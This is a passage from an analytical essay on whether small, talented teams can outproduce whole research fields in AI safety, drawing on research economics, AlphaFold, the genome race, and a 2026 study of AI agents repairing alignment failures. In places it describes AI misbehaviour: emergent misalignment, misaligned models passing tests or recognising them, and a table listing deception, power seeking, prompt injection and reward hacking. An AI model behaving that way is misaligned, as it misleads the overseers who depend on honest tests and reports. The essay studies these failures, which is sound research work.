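The six people who wrote the 2017 paper and the group that discovered emergent misalignment each led the world on one question. Neither lead lasted long, because both groups published their results. OpenAI caught up on emergent misalignment in about four months and then understood its causes better than the group that had discovered it. Ten months later the smaller group was ahead again, this time in knowing whether the repairs worked.

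The discovery by Betley's group probably saved less time than its influence suggests. Anthropic found the same kind of misalignment later in 2025 while studying reward hacking, so somebody would likely have noticed it within a year. But OpenAI credits the original paper with inspiring several groups to study the effect, and Anthropic's researchers may have learned from it what to look for. If so, the discovery could have taken much longer without Betley's group.

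Each of the three teams that published relied heavily on other people's methods, models or data. The Superalignment team, for example, could compare models across a wide range of sizes only because OpenAI had already trained them. A few people can therefore produce an important result with few resources of their own, but others have usually done or paid for much of the work behind it.

The argument from access is only partly right. Paying to fine-tune GPT-4o gave outsiders enough access to discover emergent misalignment and find faults in the fixes. Explaining it inside GPT-4o required access to the model's internal activity, which OpenAI doesn't sell. But the Bonn group found similar patterns in open models 14 months after OpenAI published its explanation, and other outsiders had started similar work on open models at about the time OpenAI started its own. The companies had the largest advantage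 in putting methods to use, because only they could train ChatGPT on human preferences or try inoculation prompting on a model that millions of people would use.

More money didn't bring more published results. An Atari run in 2017 cost about $61, while SSI has raised billions and published nothing that outsiders can assess. That comparison is a little unfair to SSI, which is attempting something far larger and is only two years old. The four cases are also unusual, because the first three are well known for having produced something, and SSI for who founded it and how much it raised. A fairer count would include the dozens of other small safety organizations, most of which have probably never led the field on anything.

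## Whether talent can make up for numbers

A heavily outnumbered team needs very productive members to produce more than everyone else combined. In the earlier examples, the required advantage was the ratio of the headcounts, so with 10 people on the team and 500 equally relevant outsiders, each member had to produce as much as 50 outsiders. That requirement is too strict if the outsiders often repeat one another's work.

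### The break-even calculation

Growth economists such as Charles Jones often assume that the combined output of *n* researchers is proportional to *n*^λ, where λ is the duplication exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much. If it is 0.75, they do 1.68 times as much, and if it is 0.5, only 1.41 times. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes." A typical example is a patent race, in which several companies do much the same research and only one gets the patent.

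Suppose each member of a team of *n* is *a* times as productive as an outsider. The team then produces *a* × *n*^λ, and *N* outsiders produce *N*^λ. The two are equal when

*a* = (*N*/*n*)^λ

For a team of 10, this gives:

| λ | Multiple needed against 100 outsiders | Multiple needed against 1,000 outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

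The middle column also applies to a world with 1,000 outsiders if only a tenth of them work on the real problem. Someone who believes that the relevant share is 10 percent and that λ is 0.5 would therefore conclude that team members must be 3.2 times as productive as outsiders, while someone who believes neither would put the multiple at 100. Many people have worked with a colleague who seemed three times as productive as they were, which makes a multiple of 3.2 much easier to believe than one of 100.

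Nobody has measured λ for AI safety, and economists don't agree on its value elsewhere. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a study of research on computer chips, crops and medicine, sets λ to 1 for its main results and tries 0.75 as a check. It also mentions that the economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, since researchers in a larger network may help each other more than they get in each other's way. If λ is 1.1, a team of 10 would need a multiple of 158 to match 1,000 outsiders.

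Bloom and colleagues expected duplication to be worse when a field doubles within a year than when it grows slowly. AI safety has grown fast, roughly doubling in three years by McAleese's count, so its λ may be lower now than it will be once the newcomers have spread out across different problems.

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, the lowest value in the table. It also found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research effort by labor. Taken literally, 0.2 would mean that one researcher produces a quarter of what 1,000 produce together, which is very hard to believe. Most of the pooled studies examined how an economy responds to somewhat more research, so their average is probably a poor guide to what would happen if ten people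 replaced a whole field.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same λ for both sides, which probably underestimates the team. Ten teammates know what the others are working on, so they duplicate less work than a thousand strangers do. If the team duplicates nothing and λ is 0.5 for the outsiders, its members need to be only 3.2 times as productive as the outsiders to match 1,000 of them, instead of the 10 times needed when λ is 0.5 for both.

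The formula also helps the team a great deal by assuming that talent multiplies its output after duplication has reduced it. Bloom and colleagues instead measure research effort by spending, so a scientist who earns twice as much counts as twice as much effort. By that method, ten people who are each worth 100 outsiders count as 1,000 researchers and have the same diminishing returns as 1,000 researchers. The team then needs a talent multiplier of 100, whatever λ is.

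The right method depends on why extra researchers add less. If they duplicate each other's work, the formula is about right, because one brilliant person doesn't unknowingly repeat her own experiments. But if the good ideas run out, she will run out of them as fast as the hundred people she replaces, and the stricter requirement applies.

Duplication makes claim (b) easier to satisfy, but it also makes a team less useful. At λ = 0.5, ten ordinary researchers working alone would produce a tenth as much as 1,000 do. But if those ten work on the same questions as the 1,000, they raise the total by only half a percent. So a team's output can be large compared with the rest of the world's and still add little to the total. A team can avoid this by choosing questions that outsiders wouldn't take up, which is how Soares defended MIRI's choice of problems.

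The economist Phil Trammell has a different objection to formulas of this kind, which is that for any λ above zero, they imply research can go as fast as anyone likes if enough people work on it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

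### How unequal researchers are

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had written. He found that the number of authors with *k* papers falls off roughly as 1/*k*². If this holds exactly, about 61 percent of authors write one paper, 15 percent write two and 0.6 percent write ten.

Lotka's law makes it possible to check roughly how large a multiple the best people in a field could have. Take 1,000 researchers who follow the law, and assume that nobody writes more than 100 papers. The ten most prolific then write about 19 percent of all the papers, and each of them writes about 23 times as many as the average of the other 990. To match those 990 in total, they would need a multiple of 99 if λ is 1, 31 if it is 0.75 and 10 if it is 0.5. So even the ten most prolific people in the field would outproduce the rest only if duplication were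 severe. (The result is sensitive to the limit. If a few people could write up to 1,000 papers, the multiple would be about 61.)

This calculation favors a small team in several ways. Lotka's law describes papers over a career, so someone who left science after one paper counts as unproductive. The head of a large laboratory also gets credit for papers that students mostly wrote. Differences in what people can do in a year are surely smaller. The calculation also uses hindsight to identify the ten winners, while a team's founder has to pick them beforehand.

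Whether anyone could do so depends on how much of the inequality is luck. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from ability in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), using the publication records of 2,887 physicists and of scientists in several other fields. They found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other. Scientists often seem to do their best work when young because they usually publish most then.

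Sinatra and colleagues model the impact of a paper as a random number multiplied by *Q*, a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. They reported that the model accurately predicts both how a scientist's citations will accumulate and recognition such as prizes. This suggests that some scientists are consistently better than others and that their past papers help to identify them, which is good news for anyone who wants to assemble an exceptional team.

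But the random number gives large fields an advantage. If 10 team members and 1,000 outsiders all have the same *Q* and write equally many papers, the chance that the best paper comes from the team is about 1 percent. A higher *Q* improves the team's odds, but the outsiders still draw a hundred times as many random numbers. This matters if one excellent idea is worth more to AI safety than hundreds of ordinary papers, as people on Yudkowsky's side tend to think.

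*Q* also measures influence on other scientists, and Yudkowsky didn't trust other scientists to recognize progress on alignment, so he can't easily use Sinatra's results to argue that a few people are much better at alignment research. No one can estimate *Q* for a newcomer who has published little, and AI safety has a lot of newcomers.

When Buck Shlegeris worked at MIRI, someone asked during a public question session why MIRI didn't do more for amateurs and independent researchers. He answered that experienced and skilled safety researchers were much more productive than other people, so they would probably do more good by spending the time on their own research. He also thought that enough very talented mathematicians and computer scientists became interested in AI safety every year for the field to be choosy about whom to help.

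Shlegeris didn't give a number, but the argument depends on a fairly large one. He said that if he had many more copies of the top researchers and could use them only for mentoring, one thing he would do is offer PhD students weekly hour-long calls. Eight such calls fill a working day. If an experienced researcher produces as much as ten ordinary ones, the field loses the output of two ordinary researchers by giving up that day each week. The calls are then worthwhile only if each student gains at least a quarter of an ordinary researcher's output, which is a lot to expect from an hour's conversation a week. If the experienced researcher produces only twice as much as an ordinary one, each student has to gain just 5 percent of an ordinary researcher's output, and refusing the calls looks like a mistake.

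Shlegeris's opinion is some evidence, because he had seen many safety researchers at work, but he was judging people in his own community by its standards. The closest thing to an outside test is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers, which compared them to the work of an unsupervised graduate student. Shlegeris's claim was about experience as well as skill. An advantage that comes from experience shrinks as other people gain it, so a team that relies on having started early should expect its productivity multiple to fall.

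### Small teams and disruptive work

A small team might matter more than its output suggests if it does a different kind of work from large teams. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) compares the work of small and large teams across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

They used an index that depends on what later works cite. For any paper, let *i* be the number of later works that cite it but none of its references. Let *j* be the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *k* the number that cite only the references. Wu and colleagues define the paper's disruption as

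*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

A paper's *D* is 1 if later works cite it but none of its references, as might happen when a new theory replaces an old one. It is −1 if they all cite the paper together with its references, as one would expect of an improvement on a known method. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, *D* is 0.4.

Small teams scored as more disruptive than large ones. They drew on older and less popular ideas, and other scientists took longer to notice their results. Large teams developed recent, popular ideas and got attention immediately. The difference in disruptiveness was greatest among the most influential works. Most of that difference also appeared when the same people worked in teams of different sizes, even after allowing for subject and type of article, so the main cause isn't that unusual people avoid large teams.

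In The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, pointed out that the pattern shows up even between teams of one and teams of ten, so it doesn't depend on enormous collaborations either. He thought small teams take more risks because they have less money and fewer careers at stake.

The length of a paper's recorded reference list can distort the index. If a database has lost the list, no later work can be counted as citing those references, so *j* and *k* are both zero and the paper gets a perfect score as soon as somebody cites it. The same happens to any other paper with no recorded references. A long list can make the score too low. If the paper in the example had cited twice as many works, 40 later works might cite only the paper, 40 both and 60 only the references. *D* would then fall from 0.4 to zero, although the discovery was the same.

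Both problems got much more attention after 2023, when other researchers used an index of this kind to argue that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. Critics replied that missing references and lengthening reference lists could produce much of the decline. The same criticism applies to team size if larger teams write longer reference lists. Comparing the same people in different teams doesn't rule this out, because a scientist may cite more when she has more coauthors. The finding is plausible, but it would be unwise to rely much on the size of the effect until someone measures it with an index free of these errors.

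Even if the finding that small teams do more disruptive work were perfectly reliable, it would give limited support to the case for a team like MIRI. It would not show that small teams do more work, or that their disruption is in a useful direction. Most of the rest of the world also works in small teams, so if small teams are more original, dozens of others have the same advantage.

The sociologist Jason Owen-Smith told The Scientist that science needs large teams to strengthen existing ideas and small teams to try risky new ideas. That gives a donor who can fund 100 researchers a reason to support several groups of ten as well as one large laboratory, but it is a poor reason to give all the money to a single group of ten.

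### Work that has to be done in order

The best argument that talent can make up for numbers is that extra people don't speed up work that has to be done in sequence. Yudkowsky also thought that this limits safety research more than it limits research on making AI more capable.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, thought the most likely reason for not getting Friendly AI was "the total serial research depth required" for a theory of how an AI can safely improve itself. He expected that work to need more mathematics and insight than unsafe AI, which people could cobble together from many separately made pieces and which would benefit more from raw computing power. He concluded that faster economic growth was probably bad news, and that he would rather time ran out in 2055 than in 2035. Muehlhauser shared this worry.

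The earlier formula for the time a problem takes (serial part + divisible part / number of people) shows how economic growth could hurt safety. Suppose building dangerous AI takes 4 years of serial work and 20,000 person-years of divisible work, with 1,000 researchers. Making it safe takes 15 years of serial work and 500 person-years of divisible work, with 100 researchers. Dangerous AI then needs 4 + 20 = 24 years and safety needs 15 + 5 = 20, so safety arrives four years early. If economic growth doubles both groups, dangerous AI needs 4 + 10 = 14 years and safety needs 15 + 2.5 = 17.5, so safety arrives three and a half years late.

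Christiano replied under the post that the argument relied on a long list of claims, which he gave less than a 1 percent chance of all being true. He compared it to saying that putting more people to work on a dam makes them less likely to understand it before it is built. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an idea look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. He said the main weak point was the central step, that Friendly AI has problems that need insight and are harder to divide among researchers than the work on unsafe AI. He put odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 on that step, though neither he nor Christiano had any data on it.

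If Yudkowsky was right about serial work, the break-even multiple is much lower. Take the two problems used earlier to illustrate mobilization, each of which would occupy ten ordinary researchers for 30 years. The first has 2 serial years and 280 divisible person-years of work. A community of 1,000 would solve it in 2.3 years, so a team of ten would have to work 13 times as fast as ten ordinary researchers to keep up. The second has 20 serial years and 100 divisible person-years. The community would need 20.1 years, so a team talented enough to work one and a half times as fast could keep up with a community a hundred times its size.

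Talent can make up for numbers only if talented people are faster at the steps that have to be done in sequence. They may be faster when a step consists of thinking. But Trammell notes that experiments and training runs include computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and a training run takes the same time whoever starts it.

Large groups can also speed up some serial steps. Suppose nobody can begin the next step until someone has a certain idea, and each researcher independently has a 5 percent chance of having it in a given year. With ten researchers, the chance of at least one of them having it within the year is 40 percent, and with a hundred it is 99 percent. The steps still come in order, but each takes less time. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks naturally serial.

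Soares returned to the subject nine years later in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), which imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work. Soares used this example to argue against researchers who justify speeding up AI by saying that their work speeds up alignment more.

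His example is a good argument for starting early, but it gives little support for staying small. Forty researchers could finish in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Four thousand could finish no sooner, but ten would need at least a century. Serial work limits the gains from adding researchers, but a team of ten can be far smaller than the size at which those gains run out.

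Soares also suggested that many people can do alignment work in parallel when it involves observing how current systems behave, but that work that needs the right concepts is more serial. In the worst case, it has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished theory and are still young enough to replace it. He thought this had happened in quantum physics, among other fields.

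One commenter said that people may have to do some of the divisible research before they can tell where researchers' time is best spent. That seems right, and it makes Soares's advice to protect serial work harder to follow. The same commenter objected that all Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineers often speed up greatly when they have to, as in wartime. Someone else replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it, but that an enormous number of engineers could help once somebody knew how.

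The record of small teams fits Soares's distinction between serial and parallel work fairly well. Within about fourteen months of the discovery of emergent misalignment, OpenAI, the group at Bonn and several others had extended the finding in different directions, mostly without waiting for one another. Logical induction developed more serially, because the researchers first had to solve two parts of the problem separately and find that the solutions were incompatible. But these are only two cases, and researchers who want to publish frequently will tend to choose problems that can be split into separate pieces.

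There is almost no direct evidence. When someone asked on a forum in 2020 for an article explaining the idea, the answers in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* offered only Yudkowsky's post and an interview in which Christiano seemed to reject it. Trammell writes that even for research in general, how quickly people can raise the limit on useful parallel work "has barely been studied." He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat others' work. The same experiment could use a safety problem, such as finding hidden flaws in a model. It would be much harder to run on the work that Soares considers serial, because the goal of that work is usually to arrive at a well-defined problem.

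## When a small team has outdone a whole field in other sciences

AI safety has no agreed way to score research, so nobody can settle how far a few talented people have made up for their small numbers. Two contests in biology come much closer to having one. A team at DeepMind beat dozens of academic groups at predicting the shapes of proteins, and the company Celera Genomics raced a public consortium to sequence the human genome.

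### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Experimenters had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), but the amino acid sequences of billions were known. Biologists had been trying for more than fifty years to calculate the shape from the sequence.

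Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). According to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organizers look for proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found, or are about to find, but haven't made public. They send out the sequences, and research groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions. The groups can't tune their methods to the answers, because those are still secret. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

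The usual score, GDT, is an average of four percentages, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* explains:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of the chain that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimeter) of its true position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the chain within the four distances scores 70. Random guesses score about 20, and a score above 90 means nearly all the details are right.

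### DeepMind's two wins

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold and returned in 2020 with a redesigned version. CASP ranks groups by how many standard deviations each group's predictions are above the average, summed over all the proteins. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives these totals, and Jumper and colleagues give the typical errors.

| Contest and measure | DeepMind | Next best group |
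|---|---|---|
| 2018, total on the hardest proteins | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| 2020, total | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| 2020, median error in ångströms | 0.96 | 2.8 |

Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic whose own entry did badly in 2018, analyzed that contest in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He estimated that the best score had improved by nearly twice as much as in a typical recent contest. The second-best group had made about the usual amount of progress, so DeepMind was roughly one contest, or two years, ahead. He seems to have been right, since other groups had passed DeepMind's 2018 results by 2020, though it presumably helped that DeepMind had explained its method to them.

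The 2020 result was much more surprising. DeepMind's median score was 92.4, and its typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom. According to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, DeepMind had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, compared with a third of targets in 2018. In 2018, AlQuraishi hadn't expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. The organizers declared the problem solved for single proteins. Two of DeepMind's researchers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

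DeepMind's team was small compared with the field but large compared with a typical university laboratory. AlQuraishi counted about ten researchers on it in 2018, against academics who probably numbered in the low hundreds. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the 2018 entry, has 19 authors, one of them a professor at University College London. In 2020, DeepMind named 19 people in its contest slides and credited "many others" at the company, and the paper published the next year had 34 authors.

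DeepMind trained the final system on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips for about eleven days, not counting earlier experiments. AlQuraishi considered this a lot of computing by academic standards but unsurprising for the problem. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought the other contestants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but split among competing groups.

If ten people competed with 200 outsiders, each of the ten would need to be 20 times as productive as an outsider to match the outsiders' total output, or about 4.5 times if the duplication exponent were 0.5. CASP ranks the best methods and doesn't add up everyone's work, so it doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers were close to that productive. A team can win with a modest advantage at the last step. The result is better evidence that a small team can solve a problem first than that it can do more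 work than everyone else. Being first may be what matters if, as some people think, AI safety needs one design that works.

### Why dozens of groups lost

AlQuraishi attributed about half of DeepMind's improvement in 2018 to good ideas and half to excellent engineering. The ideas built on the discovery that when one amino acid in a protein mutates during evolution, another that touches it in the folded shape often mutates too. Comparing related proteins therefore shows which parts of the chain are probably close together. Academic groups had been using this for about seven years, mostly to predict whether two amino acids touched. DeepMind's system instead predicted a probability for each possible distance between them, then adjusted the shape to fit those probabilities.

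Other groups had much of what they needed to build a similar system. Jinbo Xu's group had also begun to predict distances, but it kept only the most likely distance for each pair and used a simple program to fold the protein. Yang Zhang's group had a much better folding program but still predicted only which amino acids touched. AlQuraishi thought that a system combining the two groups' work might have rivaled DeepMind's. Nobody built one in time, because groups kept their methods secret until after each contest and so learned from one another only once every two years. This is a clear example of duplicated work making a large field less productive than you would expect from its size.

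University laboratories also had hardly any well-paid software engineers. In his 2020 analysis, AlQuraishi ranked the talent and dedication of DeepMind's researchers as the most important factor and organization as the second. The researchers had few administrative duties and years of experience, and they could share credit: 18 of them were joint first authors on their contest abstract. A university laboratory trains students who soon leave, and each student needs a result of their own.

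He criticized drug companies much more harshly, which had more to gain from protein structures than Google did but spent almost nothing on predicting them. Their low spending is probably better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument in *Inadequate Equilibria* than anything in AI safety, because the contest later showed how much progress had been possible.

AlQuraishi had just lost to DeepMind, and he may have found it more comfortable to blame academia's structure than its researchers. But the organizers, who weren't competing, also blamed fragmentation and wanted American funders to reconsider their preference for small, separate projects.

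### What DeepMind took from the field, and how long it led

DeepMind trained its system on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes that experimenters had found over decades. If each of the 100,000 proteins took only three months of work, the total was 25,000 years of work. Even if the 2021 paper's 34 authors had all worked full-time for the four years that AlQuraishi says the project took, they would have contributed 136 years. The system also used public collections of protein sequences, and removing two of them lowered its average score by 6.1 points.

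DeepMind also borrowed methods. The organizers wrote that its 2018 system was built directly on ideas from the CASP community, while its 2020 system relied more on DeepMind's own new insights. But one of the main features of the winning 2020 system, training a single model all the way from sequence to three-dimensional shape, had appeared earlier in a system by AlQuraishi that did badly in the contest.

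David Baker's academic group at the University of Washington, which had finished second in the 2020 contest, soon came close to DeepMind's accuracy. DeepMind had given only an outline of its new method, so Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, tried different combinations of the ideas in it and added some of their own. Their system, RoseTTAFold, was still less accurate than DeepMind's, possibly because they had less computing power. After an initial database search, it could predict the backbone of a protein with fewer than 400 amino acids in about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card. The paper appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's and less than eight months after the contest results.

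Those eight months probably understate how much time DeepMind saved, because Baker's group knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how DeepMind had solved it. Without that knowledge, the field might have taken until late in the decade, as AlQuraishi had expected. DeepMind therefore probably saved the field several years, although its large lead lasted less than a year.

### Celera and the public genome project

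The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with American government money and grew to include five other countries. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* puts its cost at $3 billion. In May 1998 Craig Venter and his partners announced the company that became Celera. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, Venter planned to finish within three years, four years ahead of the public project, and at lower cost.

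*The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the genome project, recounts that Celera had new sequencing machines that could run day and night. Celera also used a faster method, called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. The public project cut the genome into fragments of about 150,000 letters, worked out where they belonged, and sequenced them separately. Celera broke the whole genome into small pieces at random, read them, and had a computer join them where they overlapped. But the human genome contains many repeated stretches, so a piece can seem to fit in several places. Strivens (2000), in *Life Will Never Be the Same*, reported that scientists were still debating in May 2000 whether the method would work on a genome that large. By then Celera had used it on the fruit fly, working with government-funded laboratories in a partnership that Sulston (2006) discusses in *All for All*.

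The usual estimate is that Celera spent about $300 million, a tenth of the public project's $3 billion budget. But the public money also paid for genetic maps, work on other species and better sequencing technology over more than a decade, so the comparison overstates Celera's cost advantage. Celera also wasn't a small team in MIRI's sense, since its genome paper had more than 250 authors. The public consortium was larger still, with about 20 sequencing centers.

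The public project responded to Celera by asking for more money and giving priority to a rough draft. Both sides published drafts in the same week of February 2001. The public laboratories had agreed to release their data daily, so Celera could use everything they produced. *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* notes that Celera had combined the public data with its own, and that scientists had to pay for access to Celera's database.

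The two sides then argued about how much Celera had done independently. Celera had chopped the public sequence into short pieces and added them to its own data. In 2002 three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, objected that these pieces still overlapped so regularly that a computer could easily put the public sequence back together. They concluded that Celera's draft hadn't shown that the shotgun method could work alone on the human genome. Celera's scientists disagreed, and in 2004 they published an assembly made from Celera's data alone. That is good evidence that the method worked, but it doesn't show that Celera would have tied in 2001 without the public data.

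Celera's most valuable contribution may have been to make the rival public project work faster. By Venter's estimate, it would have finished around 2005, but the project finished in 2003. Better machines, which public laboratories also bought, surely saved some of those two years.

### How AI safety compares

Everyone understood the goal in both races, because a protein's shape and a genome's sequence are physical facts. Some safety research has goals nearly as clear. For example, everyone agrees that a model shouldn't recommend robbing a bank, and researchers can count how often it does. But there is no agreed description of what a safe superintelligence would do, and if Dai is right about philosophy, there won't be one soon.

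Scoring is a harder condition to meet. CASP works because an experiment provides the answer and contestants can't see it. Safety researchers could run a similar contest by planting flaws in present models and asking teams to find them. Even then, they would need to choose the test carefully, since a misaligned model can pass the usual ones, as Dubiński and colleagues found. A capable AI might also behave well because it recognizes a test, a problem that no protein poses. (The genome race had a clear goal but no blind test, and its participants were still arguing about the result years later.)

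Researchers can't experiment on systems more capable than any yet built, so a contest would have no secret experimental results to judge entries against. They can use substitutes, as in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, but a team could win every contest on those and still not know whether its method would work on a superintelligence.

The same difference affects the data. AlQuraishi pointed out that machine learning needs examples that cover most of a problem, and DeepMind had 100,000 solved protein structures. Safety researchers can study as many answers as they like from open models, but data on frontier models mostly stay inside the companies, and nobody has any examples of a superintelligence that turned out to be safe or unsafe.

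Concentrated engineering and money are easier to find, at least inside AI companies, but they also have to last. DeepMind supported its protein team through two contests, while OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team after ten months.

DeepMind also benefited because its rivals hid their methods from one another for two years at a time. AlQuraishi contrasted this with machine learning, where researchers share results every few months. Most published safety research follows the faster schedule, so a focused team has less duplicated work to avoid. Such a team may have a larger advantage where companies keep safety results to themselves.

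AlQuraishi thought DeepMind's way of working was great for answering questions but not for asking them. This makes AlphaFold an awkward example for MIRI's supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares believed the hardest part of alignment was working out what to ask, and a focused team of engineers has no obvious advantage at that. AlphaFold is a better example for someone who wants to fix a measurable fault in current models. But other companies and universities can work on such faults, and they may catch up as quickly as Baker's group did.

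### Small teams that failed

Celera and AlphaFold are famous because newcomers did well, so we can't use them to estimate how often newcomers do well. CASP is unusual because it also records the losers. In 2020, 97 groups took part, so one picked at random had about a 1 percent chance of being the winner. Most of the groups were probably smaller than DeepMind's. In roughly the decade before 2012, when many small groups were competing, the best scores on the hardest proteins hardly improved.

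Experts couldn't easily pick the winner in advance either. Shortly before the 2018 results, some contestants expected Xu's approach to win, but DeepMind won. In hindsight, it is easy to see why DeepMind was a good bet, since it had excellent machine learning researchers and had already beaten the best human players at Go, but it had almost no record in molecular biology.

Most sciences don't keep a record of the teams that failed. Ten people who work on a problem for three years and give up may publish nothing, and a company has little reason to publicize the projects it abandons. The famous examples would therefore look much the same whether one small, focused team in 50 succeeded or half of them did. To find the real rate, someone would have to list such teams when they started, write down their goals, and check years later how many had outdone their fields. The list should include MIRI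 and the Superalignment team.

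## Whether AI researchers change the comparison

DeepMind and Celera used many machines, but people did the research. If AI systems can do research too, a team of ten may no longer be limited to the work of ten researchers. Carl Shulman raised this possibility in 2013, in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, as one of his reasons for doubting that MIRI would make the difference between survival and extinction. He wrote that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build AGI in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not very superhuman but ran 1,200 times faster should be able to do it in under a month.

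At 1,200 times human speed, the AIs would do 100 years of thinking in a month, so 50 years of thinking would take them about 15 days. They would also put in between 10,000 and 50,000 person-years of work in that month, twenty times the human team's 500 to 2,500. Their speed alone would be enough without the extra labor, so the argument from serial work doesn't affect Shulman's conclusion.

Any step that stays slow does affect it. Suppose one of the 50 years is spent waiting for training runs, or for people to make decisions, and faster AIs can't shorten that wait. The project then takes a year and two weeks instead of 15 days.

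### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai doubted that the AIs could do the right kind of work. He could easily imagine a system that was very good at achieving goals but couldn't solve problems about consciousness or decision theory, which he thought people had to solve before they could build a Friendly AI. Shulman answered that such a system could predict what human philosophers would conclude, and that this was close enough. Dai replied that a system that could do that would probably be far more capable than people in many other fields, and therefore very dangerous.

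Shulman was thinking of smaller questions, such as asking an AI to prove a lemma in a form that a computer can check, or to guess which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. Dai pointed out that people would still be doing much of the work, perhaps most of it in philosophy, and he didn't see how they could finish in a month. Shulman suggested chaining the small tasks and having AIs check one another, with people looking at random samples. Dai thought this was "quite risky," because solving a 50-year problem in a month leaves almost no time for human monitoring.

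A rough calculation supports him. If checking a piece of work takes a person only 1 percent of the time needed to do it, 500 to 2,500 person-years of research need 5 to 25 person-years of checking. The original team of 10 to 50 people would need six months to do that. Finishing within the month would require 60 to 300 full-time checkers.

Dai also worried that these AIs would help more with AI capabilities than with AI safety, since they would probably be better at technical problems than at philosophy. Shulman agreed that this would make things worse, but thought people would still have plenty of options, such as using the AIs' technical skill to build other AIs that were better at philosophy, or to write software that detects and blocks unintended behavior. He also agreed that the biggest challenge was getting developers to hold back in the meantime. Dai thought cooperation on that scale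 was implausible and put most of his hope in one group getting a large lead. That view is closer to the case for a small team than his later writing is.

### Repairing ten known failures

By 2026 people could test part of this argument. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship program. They had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to repair small open models, working on one of these failures at a time:

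| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when someone applies pressure |
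| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted its score where the others could see it. As in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, the score was the share of a gap that the method closed. Here the gap was between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores for three to five benchmarks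 with a geometric mean, so a method got zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods usually reduced the bad behavior when another AI invented new situations to provoke it.

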